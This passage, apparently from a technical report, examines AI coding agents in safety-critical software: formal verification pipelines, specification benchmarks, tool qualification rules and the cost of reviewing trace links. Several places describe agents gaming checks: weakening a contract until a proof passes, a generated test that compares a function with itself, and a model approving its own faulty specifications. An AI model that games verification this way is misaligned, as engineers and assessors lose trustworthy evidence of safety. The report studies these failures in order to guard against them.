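2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the experiments, writes the Java program in stages, from the overall architecture down to the controller's logic. A developer reviews each stage. The model also lists any defaults it invented, and produces a trace file that maps each class, method and field to requirement identifiers.
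3. Scripts compile the program and look for requirements without code and code without requirements. They also enforce a restricted style of Java that the next step can process.
4. Conventional programs convert the Java into a state machine, which describes the controller's modes and the transitions between them. They then generate input for three verification tools from the Java and the state machine.
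5. Dafny checks a contract for each transition. FDR4 searches for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever without responding. Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain conditions always hold.
6. An audit looks for formal statements that would be true whatever the code did.
7. If any check fails, FORGE turns the failure into a correction prompt that points to the relevant Java code, and the model edits its program.

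Each conversion adds its own trace file. In a torque controller built this way, an auditor could look up SSR-1, find the Java method that implements it, follow the trace files to the method's Dafny contract and read the proof result. The auditor could also trace a failed proof back to a requirement. However, the language model supplies the link between the requirement and the Java method, and that link can be wrong, just as a citation in a code comment can.

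Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on three published designs: a small ground robot, the safety controller of an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks.

| | Ground robot | Underwater vehicle | Chemical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| First attempts that passed every check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs with feedback that passed every check | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
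| Attempts needed with feedback | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Runs without verification feedback that passed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The checks took between 1.6 and 14.6 minutes per run, excluding the time the model spent writing. The 30 failed first attempts are fairly weak evidence that feedback from the verification tools helps. None of the chemical detector programs compiled, and all ten ground robot programs clashed with the reserved word `clock`, which is hardly a safety fault. The last row is better evidence, because in those runs the model still received the compiler's errors and fixed them.

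FORGE's main weakness is that it generates the Dafny contracts from the Java code. If the model left the brake out of the code, the contract would probably leave it out too, and Dafny would prove that the code meets the contract. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones. A proof that the controller never gets stuck is useful, but the controller could still drive the car against the brake. They also have not proved that the conversions preserve the meaning of the Java. They describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review.

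The need to complete a proof can also change the program. The chemical detector's final mode contained no code, which was harmless in Java but prevented Isabelle from completing the proof. FORGE fixed this by adding an event that leaves the robot in the same mode. A backward trace from that code should show that it was added for the prover, or a later reader may look for a requirement that never existed.

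### Agents that generate the models

The same group's second system, RADIANT, starts from more structured requirements and produces models of the system instead of finished code. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei and colleagues describe how the engineer writes only the requirement model, capitalising general concepts and putting particular instances in quotation marks. Language model agents then produce a list of concepts, a modelling language for the domain, a model of the system and a state machine. At each stage, one agent drafts, another checks the draft and another writes the trace links. FDR checks the state machine, and a repair agent uses any counterexample to correct it.

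Each link records the version and location of the items it connects, so a program can list everything that a changed requirement affects. In a study with six participants, RADIANT cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15. The group of agents reliably produced more models with valid syntax than a single agent did, but whether the models were also more accurate in meaning depended on the language model. The links therefore still need review, even though a program can follow them.

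### SPARK and GNAT Foundry

SPARK is a version of the programming language Ada, adapted for formal proof. AdaCore sells SPARK tools and offers GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with SPARK proof and requirements traceability. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, posted on 26 November 2026, advertises that GNAT Foundry "proves every line". The value of this vendor's claim depends on what the tool proves about each line.

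SPARK projects can choose how much to prove. At the Silver level, the prover shows that the program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. At Gold, it also proves selected properties from the requirements. The torque function without the brake has no run-time errors, so it would pass at Silver.

In July 2026, an AdaCore engineer used an agent to help develop navigation software for a simulated Mars rover. The agent reached Silver without help and wrote the Gold contracts itself, but the engineer called the attempt to prove them "a mixed result". In another experiment, an AdaCore engineer had an agent translate part of OpenUxAS, a software framework for uncrewed vehicles, from C++ into SPARK. The translation worked, but the proof did not get far. OpenUxAS has no comprehensive requirements, so an agent would have had little to base functional contracts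 on anyway.

The same division appears in a larger project. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write and verify security software in SPARK, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic. The prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, establishing that selected parts compute the right results and that the rest has no run-time errors.

Wei and colleagues chose Java for FORGE partly because languages designed for proof are largely absent from industry. That is changing. NVIDIA uses SPARK, and *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026) reports that AdaCore is working with Carnegie Mellon researchers on Verus for high-integrity software.

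Adopting a prover also creates new links to maintain. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* lists the SPARK prover's assumptions and links each one to a step in the development process. For example, the prover cannot check how SPARK code interacts with code in other languages, so people review those interactions. A carmaker that proved `torque_permitted` correct but called it from unproved C code would need the same review.

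### How much can AI prove?

Agents can now write proofs on a scale that few human teams could attempt. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified core protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. They count more than three million lines of proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the study's total as about 6.5 million. The work took four weeks and covered a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

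*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a broader project from October 2026, in which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Both projects examined compiled code, so their results do not depend on the compiler translating the source correctly.

People write much less in such projects, but what they write matters more. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) counts 26,000 human-written lines in the Signal project, or one for every 250 lines of proof. It argues that the scarce human work is now writing the specification, and that the agent must not be able to edit whatever checks its output. Otherwise, an agent trying to finish a proof can weaken the contract until the code passes.

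Benchmarks suggest that agents are less reliable at writing the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing preconditions and postconditions, not solutions, for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

| Model | Specifications that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
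| Three open models | 21.5% to 25.5% |

The companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and asked the model to solve them in ordinary Python. It solved 153, so failure to understand the problems does not explain most of the errors.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

An agent can get a wrong torque function past the prover in several ways without making a mistake in the proof.

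| Contract | Wrong function that passes |
|---|---|
| Postcondition: if torque is permitted, the pedal or the cruise control is on | The version without the brake |
| Postcondition: if torque is permitted, the pedal or the cruise control is on and the brake is off | A function that always refuses torque |
| Precondition: the cruise control and the brake are never on together. The postcondition is correct | The version that lets cruise control drive against the brake |
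| Precondition: the pedal is both pressed and released | Any function at all |

The second contract is a literal translation of SSR-1, which only specifies when to withhold torque, so a car that never moves would satisfy it. The equation in the Verus example also requires the function to permit torque when it should, a condition that an engineer had to add from common sense.

The problem with the third contract is the hardest to notice, because "cruise control switches off when the driver brakes" sounds like a fact about the car. A prover will require proof that the precondition holds at each call, which should expose the problem, but nobody checks the precondition if the calling code is unproved.

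*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such defects occur. Five models, all now old, wrote Rust functions with contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that the researchers could evaluate, but only 42.3 per cent of those accepted passed all three further checks. One accepted function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would have satisfied the contract.

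Many of the remaining 57.7 per cent failed only because Verus could not prove that the contract matched a reference contract, which does not show that the contract was wrong. About 1,700 results, or 24 per cent, had firm evidence of a defect, such as a wrong output that the contract allowed, and that is still far too many for safety-critical software. A higher acceptance rate also did not mean better contracts. DeepSeek-Reasoner got 24 percentage points more tasks past the verifier than Llama 4 did, with no clear difference in how many contracts were correct.

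The formal statement can also describe the wrong program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, reports on a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the database Etcd. Claude essentially reproduced the model from a research paper on the underlying algorithm. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading models in the benchmark scored near 100 per cent on syntax and around 46 per cent on agreement with the real code. FORGE avoids this particular problem by using fixed conversion rules instead of a language model, so engineers can fix an error for every program by correcting the rule once.

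### How to catch a bad specification

The easiest check is to have the prover test whether the precondition is impossible or the postcondition is always true. This would catch the last contract in the table. FORGE needed such an audit because its early templates generated statements that were just "true", and its first attempts would otherwise have counted as successes. But Wang and colleagues found only 104 contracts of this kind among the 7,081, so an audit for empty statements misses most defects.

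Testing the contract itself finds more. The team lists inputs with right and wrong answers, and checks that the contract accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. For the torque function, eight input combinations with two possible answers each give 16 cases, which cover every possibility. The first contract in the table would fail because it allows "permitted" with the pedal and brake both on. Embedded Computing's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* notes that SPARK contracts can also run as ordinary checks during testing.

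Tests of a contract need to include invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. Without them, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent in *Verus-SpecGym* instead of 57.8. Many of the most useful cases came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs. For larger functions, though, examples cannot establish that a contract is correct. Of the contracts in *VerusEval* that passed every available example, Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent equivalent to the reference.

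A second language model is a weaker check. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models writing test suites were good at choosing inputs that expose faults but often gave the wrong expected answers, and their suites accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs. After the researchers replaced the wrong answers with those of a reference program, the suites still caught 94 per cent of faulty programs. For a safety contract, a model could therefore propose the difficult cases and a person could supply each expected answer from the requirement.

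Comparing the contract with a reference contract that someone else wrote covers every input, but the reference can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference contracts from their benchmark and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated results that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

A team can also put known faults back into the code and see whether the proof still succeeds, as mutation testing does for tests. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that DeepMind restored two old bugs in a copy of the Signal code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This is good evidence that the specification covers those two kinds of fault. The torque controller's team should at least try the version without the brake, the version that ignores it under cruise control, and the function that always refuses torque.

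### Which constraints have no formal statement yet?

Some of the running example's constraints translate easily, while others depend on facts or judgements that no contract can contain.

| Constraint | Can engineers state it formally? | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| SSR-1, when to withhold torque | Yes | Whether the brake signal follows the pedal |
| TSR-1, cut torque within 50 milliseconds | Yes in a timed model, but not in an ordinary function contract | How long the code takes on the car's processor |
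| SG-1, no acceleration without driver demand | Only after people define "driver demand" and write down assumptions about the sensors and motor | Whether the definition and assumptions are right |
| DR-1, creep with both pedals released | Yes, with a numerical torque limit | Whether that much torque is harmless |
| VR-2, no location export without a current "yes" | Yes, for data labelled as location | Location data under another name |
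| VN-1, informed consent | No | |
| Respect for the driver's autonomy | No | |

For SG-1, a prover can derive the requirement from the specification and domain knowledge, but the assumption about the brake switch has to be taken as given. Proof therefore replaces an engineer's opinion about the link from SSR-1 to the code, but the links above SSR-1 still need satisfaction arguments and evidence about the hardware.

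Proof could help most with the privacy rule that no module may bypass `export_data`, because tests cover such prohibitions poorly. AdaCore's *Tools for Space Software Development* lists correct information flow among the properties that SPARK can prove. A carmaker could use this to show that labelled location data reach the network only through `export_data`, provided that all the code involved is in SPARK and someone has labelled all the data that reveal location.

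## What do certification bodies accept from AI tools?

A proof that the torque function is correct counts as evidence only if the assessor can rely on the prover. The same applies to an AI coding agent that writes code, traceability links or tests. Either somebody checks the agent's output independently, or the manufacturer has to supply evidence that the agent is dependable enough to use without that check. Engineers call this tool qualification. It applies to one use of a tool on one project, so no vendor can sell an agent that is qualified for every use and project.

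### How aviation classifies tools

DO-178C sets out when a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify it. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, a team must qualify any tool it uses to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying the output. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, accepts this method in its guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017), though a manufacturer may propose another that is equally safe.

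DO-178C assigns a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5, based on the software's level and three criteria for the harm the tool could do.

| Criterion | What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Fail to detect an error, when the team also uses its result to drop or reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
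| 3 | Fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a team proves that `torque_permitted` meets its requirement. If the proof replaces only the review of that function against that requirement, the prover falls under criterion 3. If the team also cancels some tests because of the proof, criterion 2 applies. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and that a team using criterion 2 removes one of them. A team that cannot get the documents for TQL-4 can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but must keep the check it would have removed.

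The team that uses the tool has to write down what it needs the tool to do and test the tool in the setting where it will run. For TQL-4, the tool's requirements must also describe every function it has, and somebody must verify that the tool meets them. This is possible for a coverage tool, which has a finite list of functions, but nobody could write a complete list for a general-purpose language model.

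### Tool confidence levels in cars

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result through two ratings. A tool's impact (TI) is rated TI2 if a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related product or let one through, and TI1 if not. Tool error detection (TD) is the confidence that the rest of the development process would prevent or catch the malfunction, rated TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for low. The two ratings together give a tool confidence level (TCL).

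| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, the standard lists four methods: experience from earlier use, evaluation of how the vendor developed the tool, validation of the tool, and development of the tool to a safety standard. It highly recommends the last two for a TCL3 tool used on an ASIL D product such as the torque controller. An AI tool could conceivably be validated for a narrow task, but it is hard to imagine developing a model to a safety standard when it learns its behaviour from an enormous collection of text.

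The same agent can therefore have different ratings in two projects. If it writes `torque_permitted`, and people review the code and derive tests from SSR-1, the team can argue for TD1 and avoid qualification. If the agent also writes the tests and reviews its own code, TD3 is more realistic.

### Four uses of an agent

The aviation criteria date from 2011 and were written with code generators and test tools in mind, so deciding which one applies to an agent takes some judgement. The table covers the case where nobody else verifies the output.

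| Use | Possible harm | Criterion | Check that could replace qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A wrong condition enters the product | 1 | Other people review the code against its requirements and test it |
| Writing trace links | A false link hides a missing requirement | 3, or 2 if the team uses the links to decide which tests to skip after a change | A person reads both ends of every link |
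| Checking links | A false link gets approval | 3, or 2 if the verdict also replaces a code review | A person judges every link again |
| Writing tests | A faulty function passes | 3, or 2 if the tests justify dropping another check | A person compares every expected result with the requirement |

Pothon gives a close precedent for the last row, citing a tool that turns test cases into test procedures as an example of criterion 3. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) shows how such a tool can go wrong. A model writes a unit test for a temperature conversion, but the test gets its expected answer by calling the function under test. It compares the function with itself, so it can never fail. A test of `torque_permitted` written this way would pass on every faulty version in the running example.

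For Level A software, an agent that writes code would need TQL-1, while an agent that checks links would need only TQL-5. This gap makes sense for conventional tools because a checker cannot introduce a fault into the aircraft. But code written by an agent still has to go through reviews and tests, while a link may never be reviewed again after an agent checks it. A project could easily end up relying most on the checking agent, which has the lightest requirements.

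### What EASA told regulators in Kuala Lumpur

The clearest official position on AI tools is one paragraph in a discussion paper that EASA (2026) presented to the heads of the Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Under this position, tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". An organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Each field of aviation would apply its own risk-based filter to decide which tools need qualification.

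This is essentially the existing rule for conventional tools, applied to AI. It gives manufacturers a way to use agents without waiting for new standards. But the paper is a contribution to international discussion and has no legal force, and its wording, "may not", is weaker than "do not". EASA also doesn't define "fully" or "independently" in it, so a manufacturer would still have to agree with the regulator on what those words require of a particular project.

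### Rules for AI inside the product

Most of the new rules cover AI that flies aircraft or drives vehicles, and give little guidance on tools that write ordinary code. The difference matters because a neural network in a product has no lines of code that engineers can trace to its requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, describes a substitute for this tracing, in which developers define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and show that its training data represent them. A torque function written by an agent doesn't need this substitute, because engineers can trace it to its requirements like any other code.

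EASA published the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 August. The paper extends earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the concept paper and the rulemaking on AI trustworthiness. EASA's eventual guidance on coding agents may therefore appear outside the concept paper.

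ED-324, the main aviation standard in preparation, also concerns products. It covers aeronautical equipment "implemented with Machine Learning", and the American body SAE International will publish it as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for publication in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

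As of June 2026, ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, was a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products. If the appendix survives into the final version, it could give assessors outside aviation a common starting point. Until the standard is final, a carmaker has to argue its case under ISO 26262.

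The FAA does not appear to have issued any rule or circular on airborne code written by AI. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about AI in aircraft, although it also proposes using AI to improve system development and testing. It advises the industry to treat AI as a tool, not a human, and leaves responsibility with the system's designer. The FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* covers the agency's own staff and contractors, who must review generated content before publishing it. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* likewise finds no FAA rule on aircraft design by AI, and predicts that the agency will hold the results to its existing requirements. For software, those requirements include the DO-178C objectives, which apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

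### What independence is for

DO-178C allows a tool to replace the second person who would otherwise provide independence. ISO 26262 is stricter for the main safety reviews of an ASIL D product, requiring a reviewer who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority.

These rules protect against two problems. An author who misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the work, and an author whose project is late has a reason to approve the result. A second language model might help with the first problem, but it does little about the second if the developer chooses the model, writes its prompt and can rerun it until it approves.

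Two instances of one model have the same training and largely the same habits. Starting a new session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, which helped the models tested by Konstantinou and colleagues detect more faults. But the models Vasileva tested tended to repeat their own failures, and GPT-5.3 Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications. A second instance is a useful extra check, but these results give an assessor no reason to treat it as a second person.

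Models from different companies differ more, but they learn from much of the same public text and code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam-style questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less likely to catch each other's. The study did not measure how models review trace links, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

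People working separately can also make the same errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. Several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and an ambiguous requirement can mislead every reader. Using a human checker therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, and it is fairer to compare two models with two fallible people.

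Misreadings shared by the agent and the checker can leave many more false links after a review. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 links, 40 of them false, and the checker normally catches 90% of false links. If their errors are independent, about four false links remain. If half of the 40 come from misreadings that the checker shares, it approves all 20 of those and misses about two of the others, so about 22 remain. In both cases, the project would report that all 1,000 links were reviewed.

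A team can estimate how often the checker approves false links in its own project by planting some based on mistakes the writing agent has made, then counting how many the checker approves. Randomly altered links would be a poor substitute because they leave out the misreadings that the agent and checker share.

A second model used to check the first also needs qualification if nobody verifies its verdicts, because it could fail to detect an error and so falls under criterion 3. Adding a third model to check the second raises the same problem. The chain of checks has to end with a person or a tool that the team can qualify, such as a prover, a coverage tool or a short script that looks for orphan citations.

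### Can a language model be qualified?

Seres, whose company Astra Labs is developing AI-assisted assurance software, says that qualification under DO-330 is "currently not feasible for LLMs". One reason is that certification standards assume a verification tool always produces the same output for the same input, and language models may not, according to *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of a program verification tool.

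| What changes the answer | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same model again | Turn off random sampling and fix the seed | The provider's computers may still introduce differences |
| A new version of the model | Keep using one version | The provider may withdraw it |
| A harmless rewording of the prompt | None that is reliable | Nobody can test every wording |

Variation between runs matters less when an agent writes code than when it checks traceability links. Once an agent has written `torque_permitted`, the team verifies that file and doesn't need to regenerate it. A checker's verdict is itself the evidence, so an assessor can't rely on it if the same link passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday. Consistent verdicts wouldn't be enough either, because a model could approve the same false link every time.

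New versions are an obstacle even for conventional tools. EASA's guidance lists a new tool version among the changes whose impact a manufacturer should analyse, and Dantas and colleagues warn that each release of a fast-moving tool may need requalification. They suggest qualifying one frozen version while continuing development on another, as some vendors of conventional tools do. A carmaker could do this with a model whose weights it holds, but if it uses a model over the internet, it depends on the provider to keep the old version running for as long as the cars need updates.

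The opposing view is that qualification is unnecessary if somebody checks every output. The word "may" in EASA's paper supports this view, and the process in *DO-178C Traceability*, in which people approve the model's drafts, relies on it. Seres also accepts this route, arguing that because the models cannot be qualified, a team must label everything the models generate and track whether somebody has reviewed it. The two positions therefore lead to much the same working rule, and they differ only if checking every output turns out to be impossible in practice.

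What certification bodies accept depends on what the agent produces. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify engineering uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of an error and how observable the result is, and warn against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. A three-line torque function is easy to check. When a human writes such a function, DO-178C already requires other people to review and test it, and the human does not go through tool qualification. A list of the agent's design choices is much harder to check, because a reviewer cannot tell which choices are missing.

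Fully verifying the agent's verdicts on traceability links would mean checking every link again. The agent can still be useful without tool qualification if the team keeps its own review and uses the agent only to look for further faults. An engineer can confirm any counterexample the agent reports by running the code. If the agent reports no fault, the team gets no certification credit and still has to review the link.

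## What does traceability cost at the speed agents work?

If people have to recheck every link because the agent that checks them hasn't been qualified, the amount of work depends on how many links agents change in a day and how long a person spends on each. Certified projects have always put a lot of work into this kind of checking, but at the pace of human programmers.

### What certified projects pay

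By older industry estimates, an aircraft software developer produces 25 to 64 lines of code per day at Level D and 3 to 12 at Level A. The developer spends most of the day on requirements, reviews, tests and records. An agent can write 12 lines in seconds, but this does little to shorten the rest of the work.

Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* gives much smaller differences between levels. Level D software costs 15 per cent more than consumer or financial software of medium quality, Level C takes 35 per cent more effort than Level D, and Levels B and A add little more. Together these figures put Level C about 55 per cent above ordinary software (1.15 × 1.35 ≈ 1.55), yet Hilderman also estimates that the standard raises initial costs by only 25 to 40 per cent. The lines-per-day estimates imply a much larger gap, with a line of Level A code costing five to eight times as much as a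 line at Level D. That may be because Level A software is harder to write, but Hilderman's consultancy also sells certification training and has a reason to make the standard look affordable.

Umer compares two Level A projects for the same aircraft. One team built autopilot modes in monthly cycles, and the other built a ground collision avoidance system in the traditional sequence of phases.

| | Autopilot | Collision avoidance |
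|---|---|---|
| Functional high-level requirements | 74 | 22 |
| Reported hours per requirement | 17 | 72 |
| Hours of verification and validation per requirement | 7 | 28 |
| Share spent on verification and validation | 41% | 39% |
| Share of development effort spent on rework | 13% | 22% |
| Requirement changes accepted during development | 5 | 0 |

The shares are more useful than the hours, because Umer seems to have counted the hours that passed on the project rather than the team's combined working hours. For collision avoidance, 22 × 72 gives 1,584 hours, or nine months of full-time work for one person, but the team had 25 members. The team accepted no late changes because of the cost of verifying the software again, whereas an agent may change the code dozens of times a day.

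Neither Hilderman nor Umer gives a separate cost for trace links. The links also need continual upkeep because they go out of date between audits. Banerjee and colleagues note that developers often delay updating links when they change code, or never update them. Schlathölter describes a method by Mäder and Gotel that recognises certain changes to a design model and uses rules to update the links, but people still have to monitor the process and check the results.

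Agents can make links go out of date much faster. Suppose they make 40 changes a day, each affecting five links, and fail to update 2 per cent of them correctly. After a month of 20 working days, 80 links are wrong. In Umer's autopilot project, the certification authority reviewed samples of evidence at times agreed in advance. Under that arrangement, an outside reviewer might not see any of the 80 wrong links for months.

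### What the links are worth

The best evidence of a benefit comes from an experiment by Mäder and Egyed, which *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) summarises. They gave 71 people real programming tasks on two projects that other developers had written, with trace links for half the tasks. With links, participants worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions than without them.

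*The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021), a review of earlier studies, cites an estimate that maintenance takes 60 to 80 per cent of a software budget. If the 24 per cent time saving applied to all maintenance, it would save 14 to 19 per cent of the whole budget, before subtracting the cost of creating the links and keeping them accurate.

A follow-up study by Rempel and Mäder examined 24 medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported particular development activities and compared this with the number of defects. Components with more complete links tended to have fewer defects. Careful teams are likely to keep better links and write better code, so this does not prove that the links prevented defects. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence of cause, but it covered only two projects.

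Both studies concern human developers. A person who saves 24 per cent of an hour-long task gains about 14 minutes, which could be enough to check several links, but an agent that finishes the same task in three minutes saves 43 seconds of computing time, enough to check almost none. On a project where agents do most of the work, the case for links therefore depends on correctness and on what an auditor can learn from them. Stale links could remove even these benefits. Schlathölter warns that they can mislead developers about how the system works, and an agent could presumably follow a wrong link just as readily.

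### A model of the workload

A project without traceability links first has to recover them. For the drone project Dronology, the debate method with the broad prompt returned 752 candidate links. Checking them takes about 12.5 hours at one minute each, which is optimistic because the reviewer has to understand both a requirement and a code file. At five minutes each, it takes about 63 hours.

Only 198 of those candidates are correct, so the reviewer spends 3.8 minutes per true link even at the faster pace. Reading the whole repository finds 76 more true links but doubles the list to 1,499 candidates, which take 25 hours to check. That is almost ten minutes of checking for each additional true link, which may be worthwhile for a safety goal but not for a minor requirement such as the colour of a menu.

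Recovery happens once, but agents go on changing the code. The number of reviewers a project needs is

changes per day × links per change × minutes per check ÷ minutes available per reviewer

Suppose agents make 40 changes a day, each change touches five links, a person needs three minutes to review each link, and each reviewer can read carefully for five hours (300 minutes) a day. The project then needs 40 × 5 × 3 ÷ 300 = 2 reviewers. All these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the number of reviewers changes as they vary.

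| Case | Changes per day | Links per change | Minutes per check | Hours of checking per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Quick checks | 40 | 5 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Careful checks | 40 | 5 | 10 | 33 | 6.7 |
| Functions that serve many requirements | 40 | 20 | 3 | 40 | 8 |
| Ten times as many changes | 400 | 5 | 3 | 100 | 20 |
| Many changes to such functions | 400 | 20 | 3 | 400 | 80 |

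In the starting case, one reviewer can keep up with 20 changes a day. A single agent that finishes a change every ten minutes around the clock makes 144 a day, enough to keep seven reviewers busy. Long functions add to the reviewers' work because one edit may affect a dozen requirements.

The number of changes has probably risen faster than any other input. According to a blog post by Dynatrace, which sells software monitoring tools, GitHub's chief operating officer counted one billion commits in 2025 and about 275 million a week in 2026, roughly 14 times the earlier rate. Many of those commits are trivial, and people still make some of them, but few companies can have hired 14 times as many reviewers.

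Computing is a much smaller constraint than human review. If using a model to compare one requirement with one piece of code costs five cents, 2,000 checks cost $100. A person paid $80 an hour costs $4 per three-minute check, or $8,000 for all 2,000. Even at a dollar per check, the model would cost a quarter as much as the person, and its checks could run in parallel.

A team may not notice at once that agents are producing more changes than its reviewers can handle. In the starting case, four reviewers can handle 80 changes a day. If agents make 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 400 changes after a month. The team can clear the queue by reading faster, but at 400 changes a day the four reviewers would have 36 seconds per link, and the records would still show that a person had approved every link.

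### Checking fewer links

Change impact analysis limits checking to the parts of the system that a change could affect. If an agent edits `torque_permitted`, an engineer or a script follows its links up to SSR-1 and SG-1 and across to T-1 to T-4, then looks for functions that call `torque_permitted`. Umer's autopilot team required this analysis before anyone restructured existing code, and updated the traceability matrices in every monthly cycle. The workload model already assumes such an analysis. Without it, checking a project with 3,000 links would take 150 hours after every change.

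The analysis relies on the links it is supposed to protect, so a change to the diagnostics module will not trigger a privacy review if nobody linked that module to the privacy constraint. A program that follows function calls and data through the code can find some of the effects this misses, but it will not recognise location data under another name.

A team can also wait until the code is ready for release and recheck each affected link once, however many times agents edited the code in between. At 400 changes a day, agents touch 40,000 links in a month, which would take 2,000 hours to check. But if the project has only 3,000 links, most of those checks are repeats. Checking all 3,000 once takes 150 hours, so one or two reviewers could do it in a month, whereas checking after every change would take 20 reviewers. This probably saves more time than any other option, because the review time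 then depends on the size of the product and not on the speed of the agents. However, the team finds mistakes later, after agents may have built a month of other code on them. New features also add links, so the total will not stay at 3,000.

Risk tiers reserve people's time for the most serious hazards. If a tenth of the links belong to ASIL D requirements, people would read 200 of the 2,000 links touched each day, which would take ten hours, and a model would check the rest. But code in a low tier can affect a function in a high one. The creep function, for example, would be in the wrong tier if a designer rated it as a comfort feature. ISO 26262 therefore requires evidence that less critical software cannot interfere with more critical software in the same system.

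Using a model as a filter saves about as much. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 links are false, and the model catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. It flags 168 links, 72 of them false, and a person needs 8.4 hours to review them. The team needs two reviewers instead of 20, but eight false links get through every day, and more if the checking model misreads the same things as the coding agent. The team could not claim certification credit for the 1,832 links that nobody read unless it had qualified the model.

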